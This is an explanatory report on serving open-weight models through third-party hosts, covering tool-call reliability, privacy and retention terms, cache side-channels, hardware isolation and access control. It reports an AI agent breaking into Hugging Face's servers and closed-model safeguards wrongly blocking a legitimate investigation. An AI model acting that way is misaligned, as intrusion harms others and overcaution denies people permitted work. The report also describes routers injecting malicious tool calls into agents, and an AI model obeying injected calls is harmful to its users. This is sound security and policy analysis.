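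The error rate doesn't count tool calls that a model should have made but didn't. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, it covers only requests in which the model finished by calling a tool. A request counts as faulty if any call isn't valid JSON (the standard data format for such commands), names a tool the customer didn't offer or doesn't fit the tool's specification. By this measure, the broken vLLM copy of Kimi K2 would have had an error rate of about 12% (30 bad calls out of 248), and the thousand or so calls it never made wouldn't have counted.

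OpenRouter's benchmarks should catch some of these failures, but they are fairly coarse. A host's score on the tool-using benchmark can count after only 45 tasks, so the score of a host that succeeds 70% of the time has a standard error of about seven percentage points. OpenRouter demotes a host whose score falls two standard deviations below a baseline, the median across hosts in roughly the first three weeks of testing. If most hosts run the same faulty software in those weeks, the baseline will be too low.

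Switching hosts mid-conversation also loses the cached text, so the customer may have to pay the full input price for it again. OpenRouter customers can turn the feature off by sorting hosts by price.

### When lower precision is a fair trade

Hosts can reasonably object that customers blame quantisation for faults it didn't cause. Oliva reports that quantisation alone had no measurable effect on tool calls and considers parsers the more common cause. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) writes that OpenRouter doesn't believe any of its hosts ever reduced quality on purpose. OpenRouter depends on these hosts, so its opinion of their motives isn't independent, but it has measured billions of tool calls.

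The timing of the problems also fits this account. Hosts' scores for gpt-oss-120B differed widely six days after its release in August 2025 but were close together by September. Hosts generally fix bugs, but a host that had quantised the model to save money would have had no reason to stop after a month.

Cai and colleagues compared original models with 8-bit versions on several benchmarks. These are the average scores, in per cent, before and after quantisation:

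| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 → 61.6 | 20.4 → 15.2 | 22.6 → 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.8 → 79.5 | 33.3 → 32.6 | 28.8 → 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.4 → 87.5 | 35.6 → 35.6 | 29.6 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2 72B | 86.8 → 86.9 | 37.4 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 31.1 |

The two large models lost almost nothing, and the apparent gains are probably noise. The small ones lost more, although several of their losses are within the normal variation between runs. There is less evidence about 4-bit quantisation, but Clark found DeepInfra's 4-bit copy of DeepSeek 3.1 competitive with other hosts' copies. These results don't show that quantisation is harmless in long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil later steps.

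A small loss of accuracy in exchange for a lower price may suit a customer who sorts support messages but not one who runs a coding agent for hours. The trade is fair if the host discloses it. In 2024, only two of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues tested disclosed changes that could alter a model's output, and half of the K3 listings in October 2026 still gave no number format. Willison noted in 2025 that even knowing a host's quantisation isn't necessarily enough to predict how well its copy will perform.

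A low price doesn't prove low precision either. Decart listed K3 in the same 4-bit format as Moonshot and charged 40% less for output.

### Scores measure the host as well as the model

The choice of host can change an open-weight model's benchmark score by more than the differences evaluators hope to measure. Epoch AI ran several models on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied between hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on some hosts and below 40% on others. By comparison, changing the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss-120B moved its average only between 74% and 80%, which could have been chance.

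Much of the spread in scores came from failed requests rather than wrong answers. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or truncated replies. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked the question wrong if they still failed. Counting failures as wrong answers is a fair way to judge a service, but it understates what the model can do, and Epoch AI doesn't normally do it for the scores it publishes. In another case, OpenRouter failed to pass the reasoning setting for gpt-oss to Amazon Bedrock, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high effort.

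When GLM-4.6 was new, hosts served it noticeably worse than they served established models. A hosted copy is most likely to have faults in the first days after a model's release, when evaluators most want to test it. The developer's own service is the natural basis for comparison, but evaluators who keep their questions secret often avoid it. Faults at outside hosts may therefore explain part of the larger lag that private tests show.

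An evaluator can reduce the problem by first reproducing a published score on the same endpoint, as CAISI did on its own copies of the models. The evaluator should report the host, date, settings and number format with the result, and count failed requests separately from wrong answers. With a router, the evaluator also has to send every request to the same host. Otherwise the score may average several hosts' copies, and the same test a week later may reach a different mixture.

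## Who can see the data sent to a shared host?

Every company that handles a request to a shared endpoint can normally read it. That includes the application's maker, the router if there is one, the host and, in principle, the company that owns the host's machines. The model's developer can't see the request unless it also has one of these roles, so a prompt to a Chinese model on an American host doesn't have to reach China. Most privacy terms limit what a host keeps rather than what it can read. Special hardware can stop a host from reading prompts, but it has weaknesses.

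### What each company can read

Ordinary internet encryption protects text while it travels between two computers, and the receiving computer decrypts it. The programmer's question about a failing test crosses several such connections on its way to Kimi K3, so several companies hold it in readable form.

| Company | What it can read |
|---|---|
| Application's maker | The question, the files and instructions added to it, and the reply |
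| Router | The same text, and which account sent it |
| Host | The same text, though perhaps not which of the router's customers sent it |
| Owner of the host's machines | Whatever is in the machines' memory, if its staff or software look |
| Model's developer | Nothing, unless it is also the host |

A router decrypts each request and opens a separate encrypted connection to the host, so the whole exchange exists as plain text inside the router, as Xie, Wu and colleagues point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). A dishonest router could also alter a reply, and a coding agent might then run a command that the model did not generate. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 commodity routers. Nine inserted malicious tool calls, and 18 misused passwords or keys that passed through them.

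The host's servers need the text in readable form because the model computes on the tokens themselves. Many hosts rent their machines from another company, which may also have access to the data. During inference, the prompt, the reply and the KV cache are unencrypted in memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read them there, including anyone who controls the server's operating system or has physical access to the server.

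The model's developer doesn't see the data, because running a copy of the weights doesn't involve contacting the developer. According to DeepInfra's *Data privacy*, the company shares prompts with third parties only when a customer picks a Google or Anthropic model, since it has to pass those prompts on to Google or Anthropic. An agent built on a Chinese model could still send data elsewhere by writing a tool call, but only if the application executes the call.

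### What "zero data retention" covers

A host that offers zero data retention promises not to store prompts and replies once it has finished with them. The terms differ, and the table compares those in Fireworks' *Zero Data Retention*, Together AI's *Zero data retention* and DeepInfra's page with those of the router OpenRouter.

| Company | Default | What it keeps anyway | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
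| Fireworks | No storage of text for open models | Metadata, such as token counts | One interface stores conversations for 30 days unless the customer turns this off |
| Together AI | No storage for new organisations | Token counts, model names, times, uploaded files | Organisations that have prompt storage turned on |
| DeepInfra | No storage on disk | Request number, cost, sampling settings | May log "a small portion of requests" for debugging or security; may store bulk jobs on disk for a time |
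| OpenRouter | Stores no text itself, but may use hosts that do | Activity logs | Suspected child abuse material; tools and plug-ins; some hosts that store text to prevent abuse |

All three hosts hold text in memory while they process it, and Fireworks may keep parts of a prompt there for several minutes so it can reuse them. OpenRouter doesn't count this kind of caching as retention.

Even a careful customer can miss the exceptions. By default, Fireworks stores nothing on most of its service, but its Responses API, which copies the format of an OpenAI product, stores prompts, replies and tool calls. At Together AI, turning storage off affects only later requests, so the customer has to delete older data separately. DeepInfra promises in its *Privacy Policy* not to store inputs and outputs without explicit consent, but on its technical page it reserves the right to log some of them.

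OpenRouter's zero-retention setting mainly limits which hosts can receive a customer's prompts. With it on, prompts may still go to hosts with "Safety Retention", OpenRouter's term for keeping text only to prevent abuse. Since 18 October 2026, Google has been able to keep prompts for up to 90 days if its safety software flags them, and some open-weight models on Vertex, Google's cloud AI service, also come under Safety Retention. Enterprise accounts exclude such hosts by default, but other accounts have to choose to. The setting doesn't cover a web search tool that passes part of a prompt to another company.

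OpenRouter records the data policy each host reports to it and assumes that a host with an unclear policy stores data and trains on it. This is cautious, but customers still have to trust the hosts, because outsiders can't detect a stored copy. Mistral's *Zero data retention* explains that the French developer, which also hosts its own models, reviews each request for zero retention and may refuse it. Akamai advertises zero retention together with audit logging of inference calls, so its customers have reason to ask what the log contains.

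### Abuse logs, legal orders and location

Hosts that keep text often cite abuse or legal duties as the reason. OpenRouter announced that from 27 October 2026 it would screen every request for child sexual abuse material, including requests under zero retention. It may keep flagged content for human review and reports to the authorities, and may hold it for as long as the law requires. Screening software makes mistakes, so even a customer with the strictest setting can't assume that no employee will ever see a prompt.

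Courts and governments can also demand data. DeepInfra's policy allows it to disclose personal information in response to a court order or a government request. The strongest practical benefit of zero retention is that a host can't hand over prompts it never stored. The host can still hand over account details and records of when a customer used which model, and an order might also require the host to start storing text. According to OpenRouter's help page, customers can't have their activity logs deleted.

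The machine's location matters because local law applies to it. DeepInfra warns that it may process data in the United States. Together AI offers private deployments in the European Union on dedicated endpoints, and OpenRouter lets customers on its business plans keep prompts and replies within the EU or the US. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American company controls even if it is stored abroad. If an American host runs K3 in Frankfurt, European privacy law applies, but US authorities may still be able to obtain what the host keeps. Moonshot receives no data in this case.

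### What a shared cache can reveal

Prefix caching saves a host from processing the same opening text twice. If all customers share one cache, an unusually quick reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 companies for this in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account at each company, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account. They compared the second account's wait for the first token with the wait for completely new random prompts, which no cache could contain.

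Without a shared cache, both groups of waiting times should follow the same distribution. The test measures the largest gap between them:

D = the largest value, over all times t, of F_repeated(t) − F_new(t)

Here F(t) is the share of replies that had begun by time t. With 250 measurements in each group, chance alone produces a gap of at least D with a probability of roughly e^(−250D²). Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10⁻⁸, which makes false alarms very unlikely. To meet that threshold, D had to be at least about 0.27, meaning that at some moment the share of replies that had begun was at least about 27 percentage points higher for repeated prompts than for new ones.

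The audit detected caching at eight companies, and at seven of them at least one model had a cache shared among all customers. The seven included Fireworks, DeepInfra and OpenAI. OpenAI's shared cache was for a model that turns text into numbers for search. The audit detected no caching at Together AI, which one of the researchers co-founded, a connection the paper discloses. The researchers reported their findings to the companies in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five companies made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

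This leak only lets someone check whether text they have already guessed was probably in the cache. Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct unknown prompts in practice, because one wrong token ruins the match. They thought reconstruction might be easier for standard forms in which only a few personal details vary.

Hosts can stop the leak by giving each customer a separate cache. Commercial services now generally separate caches by account or organisation, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). Gu and colleagues had also suggested delaying quick replies to look like slow ones, but Sun and Xiao found that this isn't enough, because the time saved still affects other requests on the same server.

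A router can undo this separation by sending all its customers' requests through its own account, because the host then sees one customer and gives them all one cache. *CacheProbe* (2026) found this at all three hosts it tested through OpenRouter's default mode. Customers who went to those hosts directly, or used OpenRouter with their own host key, had separate caches. *KeyPooling* (2026) likewise concludes that the protection holds only if the original customer's identity is passed all the way to the cache. OpenRouter's zero-retention setting doesn't help, because it permits caching.

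### How Replicate's isolation failed

Sharing a machine is riskier when customers can upload their own models, because a model package can contain ordinary program code. Replicate, a platform that runs such models, learned in January 2024 that a malicious model could reach other customers' data. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, reported in *The risk in malicious AI models* that an attacker could have read the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers and changed the results.

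Replicate ran each uploaded model beside a trusted program that gave it work. In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (2024), Replicate's staff explained that the two were otherwise separate but shared a network, over which the trusted program exchanged unencrypted messages with the rest of the platform. On 2 February, less than 24 hours after speaking with Wiz, Replicate removed the network privileges that had made eavesdropping possible. Since 20 February it has encrypted all internal traffic from the machines that run models. Its staff found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

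SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* describes a similar failure at the software company SAP, the third that Wiz had found at an AI service, after Hugging Face and Replicate. A later talk by Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025), *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, covered a flaw in the software that gives containers access to NVIDIA's GPUs. Containers separate programs while letting them share one operating system. The speakers advised hosts not to rely on containers as the only barrier and to add virtual machines, which separate customers more strongly.

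A shared endpoint for K3 is less exposed to this kind of attack because its customers send text rather than code, but the same host may run uploaded models elsewhere on its network. A dedicated endpoint doesn't necessarily remove the risk, because Replicate's problem was in the network and in a queue that held many customers' requests, not in shared GPUs.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing uses features of the processor to keep a machine's operator from reading what runs on it. For a hosted model, the process goes roughly like this:

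1. The host starts the model's software in a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host's own operating system never has.
2. The processor calculates a short code from the software it has loaded. This code, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own. Producing this signed evidence is called attestation.
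4. The customer's software, or a key service acting for the customer, checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the expected one. It releases the key that unlocks the customer's data only if they match.
5. The protected machine decrypts the prompt and runs the model. The hardware encrypts data that travels between the processor and the GPUs, and also between GPUs.

Confidential computing can slow inference only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss of speed on NVIDIA's H100, which shrank with larger batches. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss, but the larger of its two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests with protection than without it.

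Asad and Grunseid tested the same server, with newer B200 GPUs, with and without protection. With protection, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Throughput could fall by 30 to 40% with unmodified serving software, mostly because the software sends the GPU many small commands and the hardware has to encrypt each one. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they report that NVIDIA found similarly low losses.

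These figures may be too optimistic for K3. They come from workloads with long replies, and Asad and Grunseid warn that long prompts with short replies can have much higher overhead. Coding agents send such requests, although prefix caching reduces the prompt processing. The tests also used only one server with eight B200s, which can't hold K3, and didn't measure transfers between servers.

### What the hardware doesn't guarantee

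Attestation identifies the software but doesn't prove it is harmless. A program that copies every prompt into a log can still have a valid measurement. Customers therefore need published source code that they or someone they trust can inspect, and a way to confirm that this code produces the attested measurement. Shorter code is easier to check. Xie and colleagues built a router whose protected part has only 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds to each request. The router's operator can't read the text but can still see its length and timing. The host behind the router can read everything unless it also uses protected hardware.

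Physical access is a more serious problem. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device placed between a server's memory and its socket. TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign attestations, so an attacker could make an unprotected machine look protected. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a real fix would require changes to the processor's memory encryption, and considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

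This kind of attack requires physical access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre is still much safer than an unknown one. Sakurai proposes that organisations sign the identity number of each chip they manage, so that customers can check who operates the data centre it is in. But customers would then have to trust the operator again, which the technology was meant to make unnecessary.

### Protecting weights from customers

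A developer can use the same mechanism to control its weights on a customer's machine. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer supplies encrypted weights and sets the conditions for decrypting them. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a key service sends the machine a one-time challenge, checks its signed measurement and releases the key only if everything matches. The developer can later withdraw access.

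This is no use for K3's published weights, which anyone can already copy, but it might suit a company that has trained an open-weight model further on private data, or a closed developer whose customers insist on running the model in their own country. Those customers would have the model on their own hardware but couldn't read or copy the weights.

OPAQUE tried the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public version proves less, because its 91 tests check the logic with made-up evidence and skip the GPU's signatures. The physical attacks also matter more for the weights than for a customer's prompts, because a customer who wants to steal the weights has the server in its own building. A valid signature doesn't reveal whether someone has extracted the signing key.

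### Privacy and the detection of misuse

A host that stores no text, or can't read it, has less information for detecting someone who uses its service to prepare a cyberattack. Software can still scan each prompt in memory and block it or raise an alarm without keeping harmless ones, so this screening is compatible with zero retention. But some serious misuse shows up only across many requests, as OpenAI argues in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). For instance, a person may test a model's safeguards repeatedly or divide the work among several accounts.

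Anthropic responded to this problem by requiring business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on those terms. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse in text that stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only limited information, such as the type and severity of the suspected misuse.

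OpenAI can act on such a signal, but its staff can't read the text to check whether it was a false alarm. They depend on the customer to explain or share the evidence, which works better when the customer is a company investigating one of its users than when the customer is the suspect. Under OpenAI's API terms, customers with zero retention are already responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

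Hosts of open-weight models could take a similar approach with confidential computing. A host could put the detection software inside the protected machine and publish its code, so that customers could verify what it reports. To find patterns over several days, the software would have to keep some history, even if only encrypted, so the host could no longer promise that nothing remains after each request.

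Competition between hosts makes such monitoring less likely. A business that objects to one host's logging can get K3 from another the same day, whereas rejecting Anthropic's 30-day rule means giving up Fable 5. Unless all hosts face the same requirement, each has a commercial reason to keep as little data as its customers want.

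## What control over access remains once the weights are public?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it controls access only to its own service. Hosts have most of the same control over their customers, because that control comes from running the machine rather than from having made the model. Nobody controls access for people who run a copy on their own hardware. Hosts can slow down or deter many people who want to misuse a strong open-weight model, but they can't stop someone with the money and skill to run it alone.

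### What the operator of a closed model can do

Every request to a closed model goes through its operator. The operator can identify customers, monitor what they do, filter prompts and replies, limit usage, cut customers off, update the model and withdraw it. Toh and Jain (2026) give a similar list in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and point out that a developer loses each of these controls over any downloaded copy.

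Large companies already use most of these controls, as Ansari (2026) describes in *Beyond Training*. Anthropic asks for identity documents in some circumstances. It limits customers in its lowest paid tier to 50 requests a minute, compared with 4,000 in a higher tier. It can also slow down, suspend or remove customers who break its rules. OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse. In one case, Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

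The operator of a closed model can also fix a fault for all its customers at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The closed model's operator keeps these controls only as long as nobody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

### Who holds each lever

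The table shows who holds each lever over an open-weight model in the five ways of running one.

| Lever | Developer's own service | Shared endpoint | Dedicated endpoint | Rented GPUs | Owned hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Developer | Host, or the router if there is one | Host | Rental company | Nobody |
| Watch use | Developer | Host and router | Host | Rental company, but normally only how busy the chips are | Nobody |
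| Filter prompts and replies | Developer | Host and router | Host, if it puts a filter in front of the model | Customer | Customer |
| Limit use | Developer | Host and router | Host, through the hardware it reserves | Rental company, through the number of GPUs | Nobody |
| Cut off a customer | Developer | Host and router | Host | Rental company | Nobody |
| Update the model or its safeguards | Developer | Host | Customer, within what the host supports | Customer | Customer |
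| Withdraw the model | Developer | Host, from its own machines | Host, from its own machines | Customer | Customer |

When customers reach a shared endpoint through a router, the router and the host each control part of their access. A host that notices misuse may need the router's help to ban the person responsible, because it may not know which of the router's customers sent the request. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow OpenRouter to suspend a customer's access to a model at the request of the company that provides the model.

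A company that rents out bare GPUs knows who pays and can end the rental, but it doesn't run the model and can't easily put a filter in front of it. When customers own the hardware, they hold all the remaining controls. A bank can use these to restrict its own staff, but they offer little protection against a customer who wants to misuse the model.

People who have a model's weights can also remove the safeguards that its developer trained into it. Ansari notes that filters a host runs around the model can still work after that, because they are separate from the weights. A host that relies only on the model's own refusals is protected only while its customers use the original version.

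The developer keeps a little influence over other companies' copies. Moonshot and Meta could refuse to sign agreements with large hosts that ignore misuse, or make filters a condition of signing. Moonshot's published licence for Kimi K3 doesn't require filters and permits any lawful use. Other developers ban particular uses in their licences but have trouble enforcing the bans. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's Llama models despite an explicit ban. Warnings in a model card are even weaker, because model cards are not enforceable contracts (Stanford CRFM, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, 2024).

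A developer can also ask Hugging Face to take the files down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions, but motivated people can still find copies elsewhere.

Developers have much more control before they publish the weights. They can test a model, release it in stages or leave dangerous material out of its training data. Bengio and colleagues report that leaving such material out prevents harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Moonshot had every control a closed operator has during the days when it sold K3 and K3.1 Pro only as a service.

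### What hosts' terms require

Hosts ask for little proof of identity. An OpenRouter customer must be at least 18 and may have to give contact details, such as an email address. Customers can pay by card or cryptocurrency. The minimum purchase is $5, which buys about 330,000 output tokens of K3 at Moonshot's price, before fees. OpenRouter forbids false identities and can ask for more information to check that a customer is following a model's terms, but it doesn't list an identity document as a sign-up requirement. Fireworks requires customers to be able to form a binding contract and to obey the law, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Amazon and Google identify customers through their cloud accounts, but Ansari distinguishes this from a full know-your-customer check.

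Hosting services have broadly similar bans on misuse. Together AI forbids customers from developing weapons or malware, according to ConductAtlas. CloudSigma's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans malware, autonomous cyberweapons and tools for breaking into systems without permission. OpenRouter bans illegal use and violations of a model's own terms. Amazon Bedrock customers may also have to accept the model seller's terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

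Content filters differ more between services. Amazon sells a filter for Bedrock that customers configure themselves. Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm, but they can't change its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. Ansari describes these services in general, so the filters on a particular open-weight model may differ. Optional filters help an honest company control what its users do with its application, but a customer who intends misuse can leave them off. OpenRouter's terms allow it to screen prompts for known malware but don't require it to.

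Fireworks, Together AI and DeepInfra normally store no prompts or replies for open-weight models, so they have to recognise misuse as it happens or rely on metadata such as token counts.

Customers who upload their own models create another gap. Together AI offers dedicated containers for custom models, and Fireworks (2026) trains and serves custom models for companies such as Uber and Shopify. A customer could upload a model with its safeguards removed. CloudSigma forbids customers to circumvent safety measures built into models, and Together AI bars them from bypassing safety filters, according to ConductAtlas. Neither rule clearly covers a model altered elsewhere before upload. The bans on weapons and malware still apply, but they restrict how customers use a model rather than which models they can upload.

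OpenRouter has a stricter rule for people who test safeguards by trying to break them. They must apply in writing and often get an answer within five business days. OpenRouter warns that it and the model providers monitor for unauthorised attempts and will flag them, and that such attempts will probably lead to a ban.

### How much hosts enforce

Hosts have broad powers to enforce these rules. OpenRouter can close an account at any time and for any reason, and Fireworks can do so with or without notice or cause, according to ConductAtlas.

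There is little public evidence of how often hosts of open-weight models restrict access because of misuse. They don't seem to publish how many accounts they have closed, requests they have blocked or uploaded models they have refused. OpenRouter's warning about its monitoring is the company's own description of its system and includes no figures.

Developers haven't disclosed much about enforcement either. In 2024, Stanford CRFM found that three of ten developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies. Still, Anthropic's account of the biological weapons case discloses more than hosts of open-weight models have. Hosts may be doing more than they publish, since a company has reasons not to reveal that criminals use its service or how it catches them. But outsiders can't tell a host that screens carefully from one that doesn't screen at all.

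### Hosting as a checkpoint

The case for relying on hosts is that most people who could download K3 can't run it, and that only 21 companies, including Moonshot, hosted it in October 2026. Traffic is also concentrated in large hosts such as Fireworks, which nearly tripled its daily volume between its last two funding rounds. If a few dozen companies serve most users of the strongest open-weight models, those companies could do much of what Anthropic does to control access to Claude.

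The idea comes from earlier proposals about training. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that companies that rent out large amounts of computing power could keep records, verify what customers claim and enforce rules. Janet Egan and Heim compared this to the checks that banks make on their customers. Ansari thinks the argument also holds for inference, but that nobody has worked out how to apply it there. A customer who trains a large model is easy to identify and runs one long job, while inference customers send huge numbers of small, automated requests. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance for the industry, also says that people often overlook companies such as hosting services when they discuss how to reduce harm from open models.

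Hosting services can control access effectively only while the strongest models are too large for cheap hardware, most hosts apply similar rules, and hosts can see enough to recognise misuse. Each of these conditions is only partly met.

### What a refused customer can do next

A customer whom one host has refused has several other options, some of them cheap.

| Option | Cost | Who could still refuse |
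|---|---|---|
| K3 on another host's shared endpoint | The usual price per token | The other host |
| K3 on a dedicated endpoint with eight B300s | $88 an hour | The host |
| K3 on eight rented B300s | About $18 an hour | The rental company |
| gpt-oss-120B on a dedicated GPU with 80 GB of memory | $2.90 an hour | The host |
| gpt-oss-20B on a laptop with 16 GB of memory | Nothing beyond the laptop | Nobody |

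The dedicated endpoint prices are what Fireworks charged in April 2026, according to Wyse's *Fireworks AI pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* (2026). The $18 figure is based on the $2.26 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis used in its cost estimates, and a small customer may pay more. The memory figures for the gpt-oss models come from Kilo, which makes coding tools.

Renting GPUs is the biggest problem for the argument. K3 is too large to run on almost anyone's own computer, but renting enough GPUs for it costs less than $450 a day at SemiAnalysis's price. The renter also needs the skill to set it up, and a lone user pays more per token than a customer of a shared endpoint. Those obstacles would stop many amateurs, but not a criminal group that already runs its own servers. The rental company could check who its customers are, but it normally wouldn't see their prompts.

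Smaller models also catch up. The gpt-oss models are much weaker than K3, but Epoch AI estimates that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the frontier within a year. The largest open-weight models lag the frontier by roughly three to six months, so most people need a host to get a given level of capability for about six to nine months, until a model that runs at home reaches it. The estimate is rough because it concerns general ability, and a dangerous skill may spread faster or slower.

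Even without renting, a refused customer can try another host. Suppose each of the other 20 companies that hosted K3 would refuse the same customer with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one accepts is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If each host refused 99% of the time, the chance would still be about 18%. In practice hosts don't decide independently. If they used the same filter or shared a list of banned customers, someone refused by one would be more likely to be refused by all. But a single host that never checks would still accept people the other 20 refuse. The share of ordinary traffic that careful hosts carry is therefore a poor measure of how much misuse they prevent, because the people they turn away will look for the careless ones.

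No single government can reach every host, either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. The United States and China had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. Epoch AI's data put about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States. American rules could therefore cover most of the capacity, which matters for someone who wants to run thousands of copies, but a single copy needs only eight suitable GPUs anywhere in the world. Moonshot itself sells access to K3 from China.

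### What a host can detect

A host can read each request during processing, but it has to find the few harmful ones among a very large number of ordinary ones.

If Fireworks' requests averaged 142,000 tokens, as in SemiAnalysis's typical coding request, its 40 trillion tokens a day would come to about 280 million requests. If one request in a million were serious misuse, a filter that caught 90% of those but also flagged 0.1% of harmless requests would flag about 250 harmful requests and 280,000 harmless ones every day. For at least half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless request in a million.

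*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) proposes an automated system that keeps and inspects logs only when a very precise filter flags a particular kind of misuse. This would limit the intrusion into customers' privacy, but a filter designed to raise fewer false alarms would miss more misuse. It would also miss a plan spread over several hosts.

The paper also considers having cloud companies monitor how much computing power customers use. Searching a large program for security flaws, for example, can take an unusual amount of inference, which a company could notice without reading any text. But according to the paper, such jobs probably won't stand out, because coding agents that legitimately work through the night are now common and produce much the same pattern.

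Hosts could improve detection by sharing information, so that a customer banned by one would have trouble joining another. They would need a reliable way to recognise the same person, and an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet don't provide one. Stronger identity checks would help, but they would burden the great majority of customers, who do nothing wrong, and some critics consider them incompatible with privacy rules.

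### Delay without prevention

Partial control can still be useful, although these weaknesses rule out complete control. If every host refused 90% of attempts, a would-be attacker would need ten tries on average. Each try takes time, may cost money and leaves a trace for investigators. Many people would give up or make a mistake, just as removing a model from Hugging Face stops many casual users even though copies remain elsewhere.

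Ansari's ratings of 20 controls on inference support this modest view. Fifteen already have a working commercial basis, including customer accounts, rate limits and output filters, but they are ready only for use when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium ability. Ansari rated no control adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Output filtering was rated adequate in two of the 12 combinations of attacker's role and ability, partly adequate in five and inadequate in five. These ratings are judgements based on documents rather than tests. A second person rated seven of the controls and agreed exactly with Ansari on five.

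The value of a delay depends on the danger. If attackers get a new hacking ability six months later, software companies can use that time to find and repair flaws with the same or better models. A delay of a few months would help much less against a new disease, because defences take much longer to develop. In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case.

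Controls also hinder legitimate work. CBS News reported that after agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation because they misclassified it as an attack, so its staff turned to open-weight models. If hosts applied equally strict filters to every open-weight model, anyone unable to run one themselves would lose that alternative.

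### The dispute over publishing the most capable weights

If hosts can only partly control access, the remaining way to keep a dangerous model under control is not to publish it. Researchers who favour this for the most capable models point out that a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one.

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, propose sorting AI systems into three tiers. An independent body would judge each system by its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The worst result would decide:

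tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety)

A system of moderate ability could be placed in the top tier if it can acquire resources or change how it runs without supervision. The weights of learning tools in the lowest tier would be open to everyone. Systems in the top tier would be available only to approved organisations, through a hosted service or a similar arrangement with identity checks and logs.

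Toh and Jain also argue that safety tests lose their meaning once a model's weights are public. A developer tests one version, but other people then retrain it, merge it with other models or connect it to tools. Nobody has to test these modified versions before using them, so a finding that the original is safe may not hold for them.

Özcan and colleagues would have developers provide credible evidence that they can manage the risks before publishing weights. One obstacle they recognise is that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A developer that holds back alone gives up the benefits of openness and may prevent little harm.

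Much of the debate concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If a similar model is already public, publishing another adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can still add up to a large one. In 2024, the US agency NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead. Open-weight models have become far more capable since then, so its conclusion needs to be checked against newer evidence on attacks.

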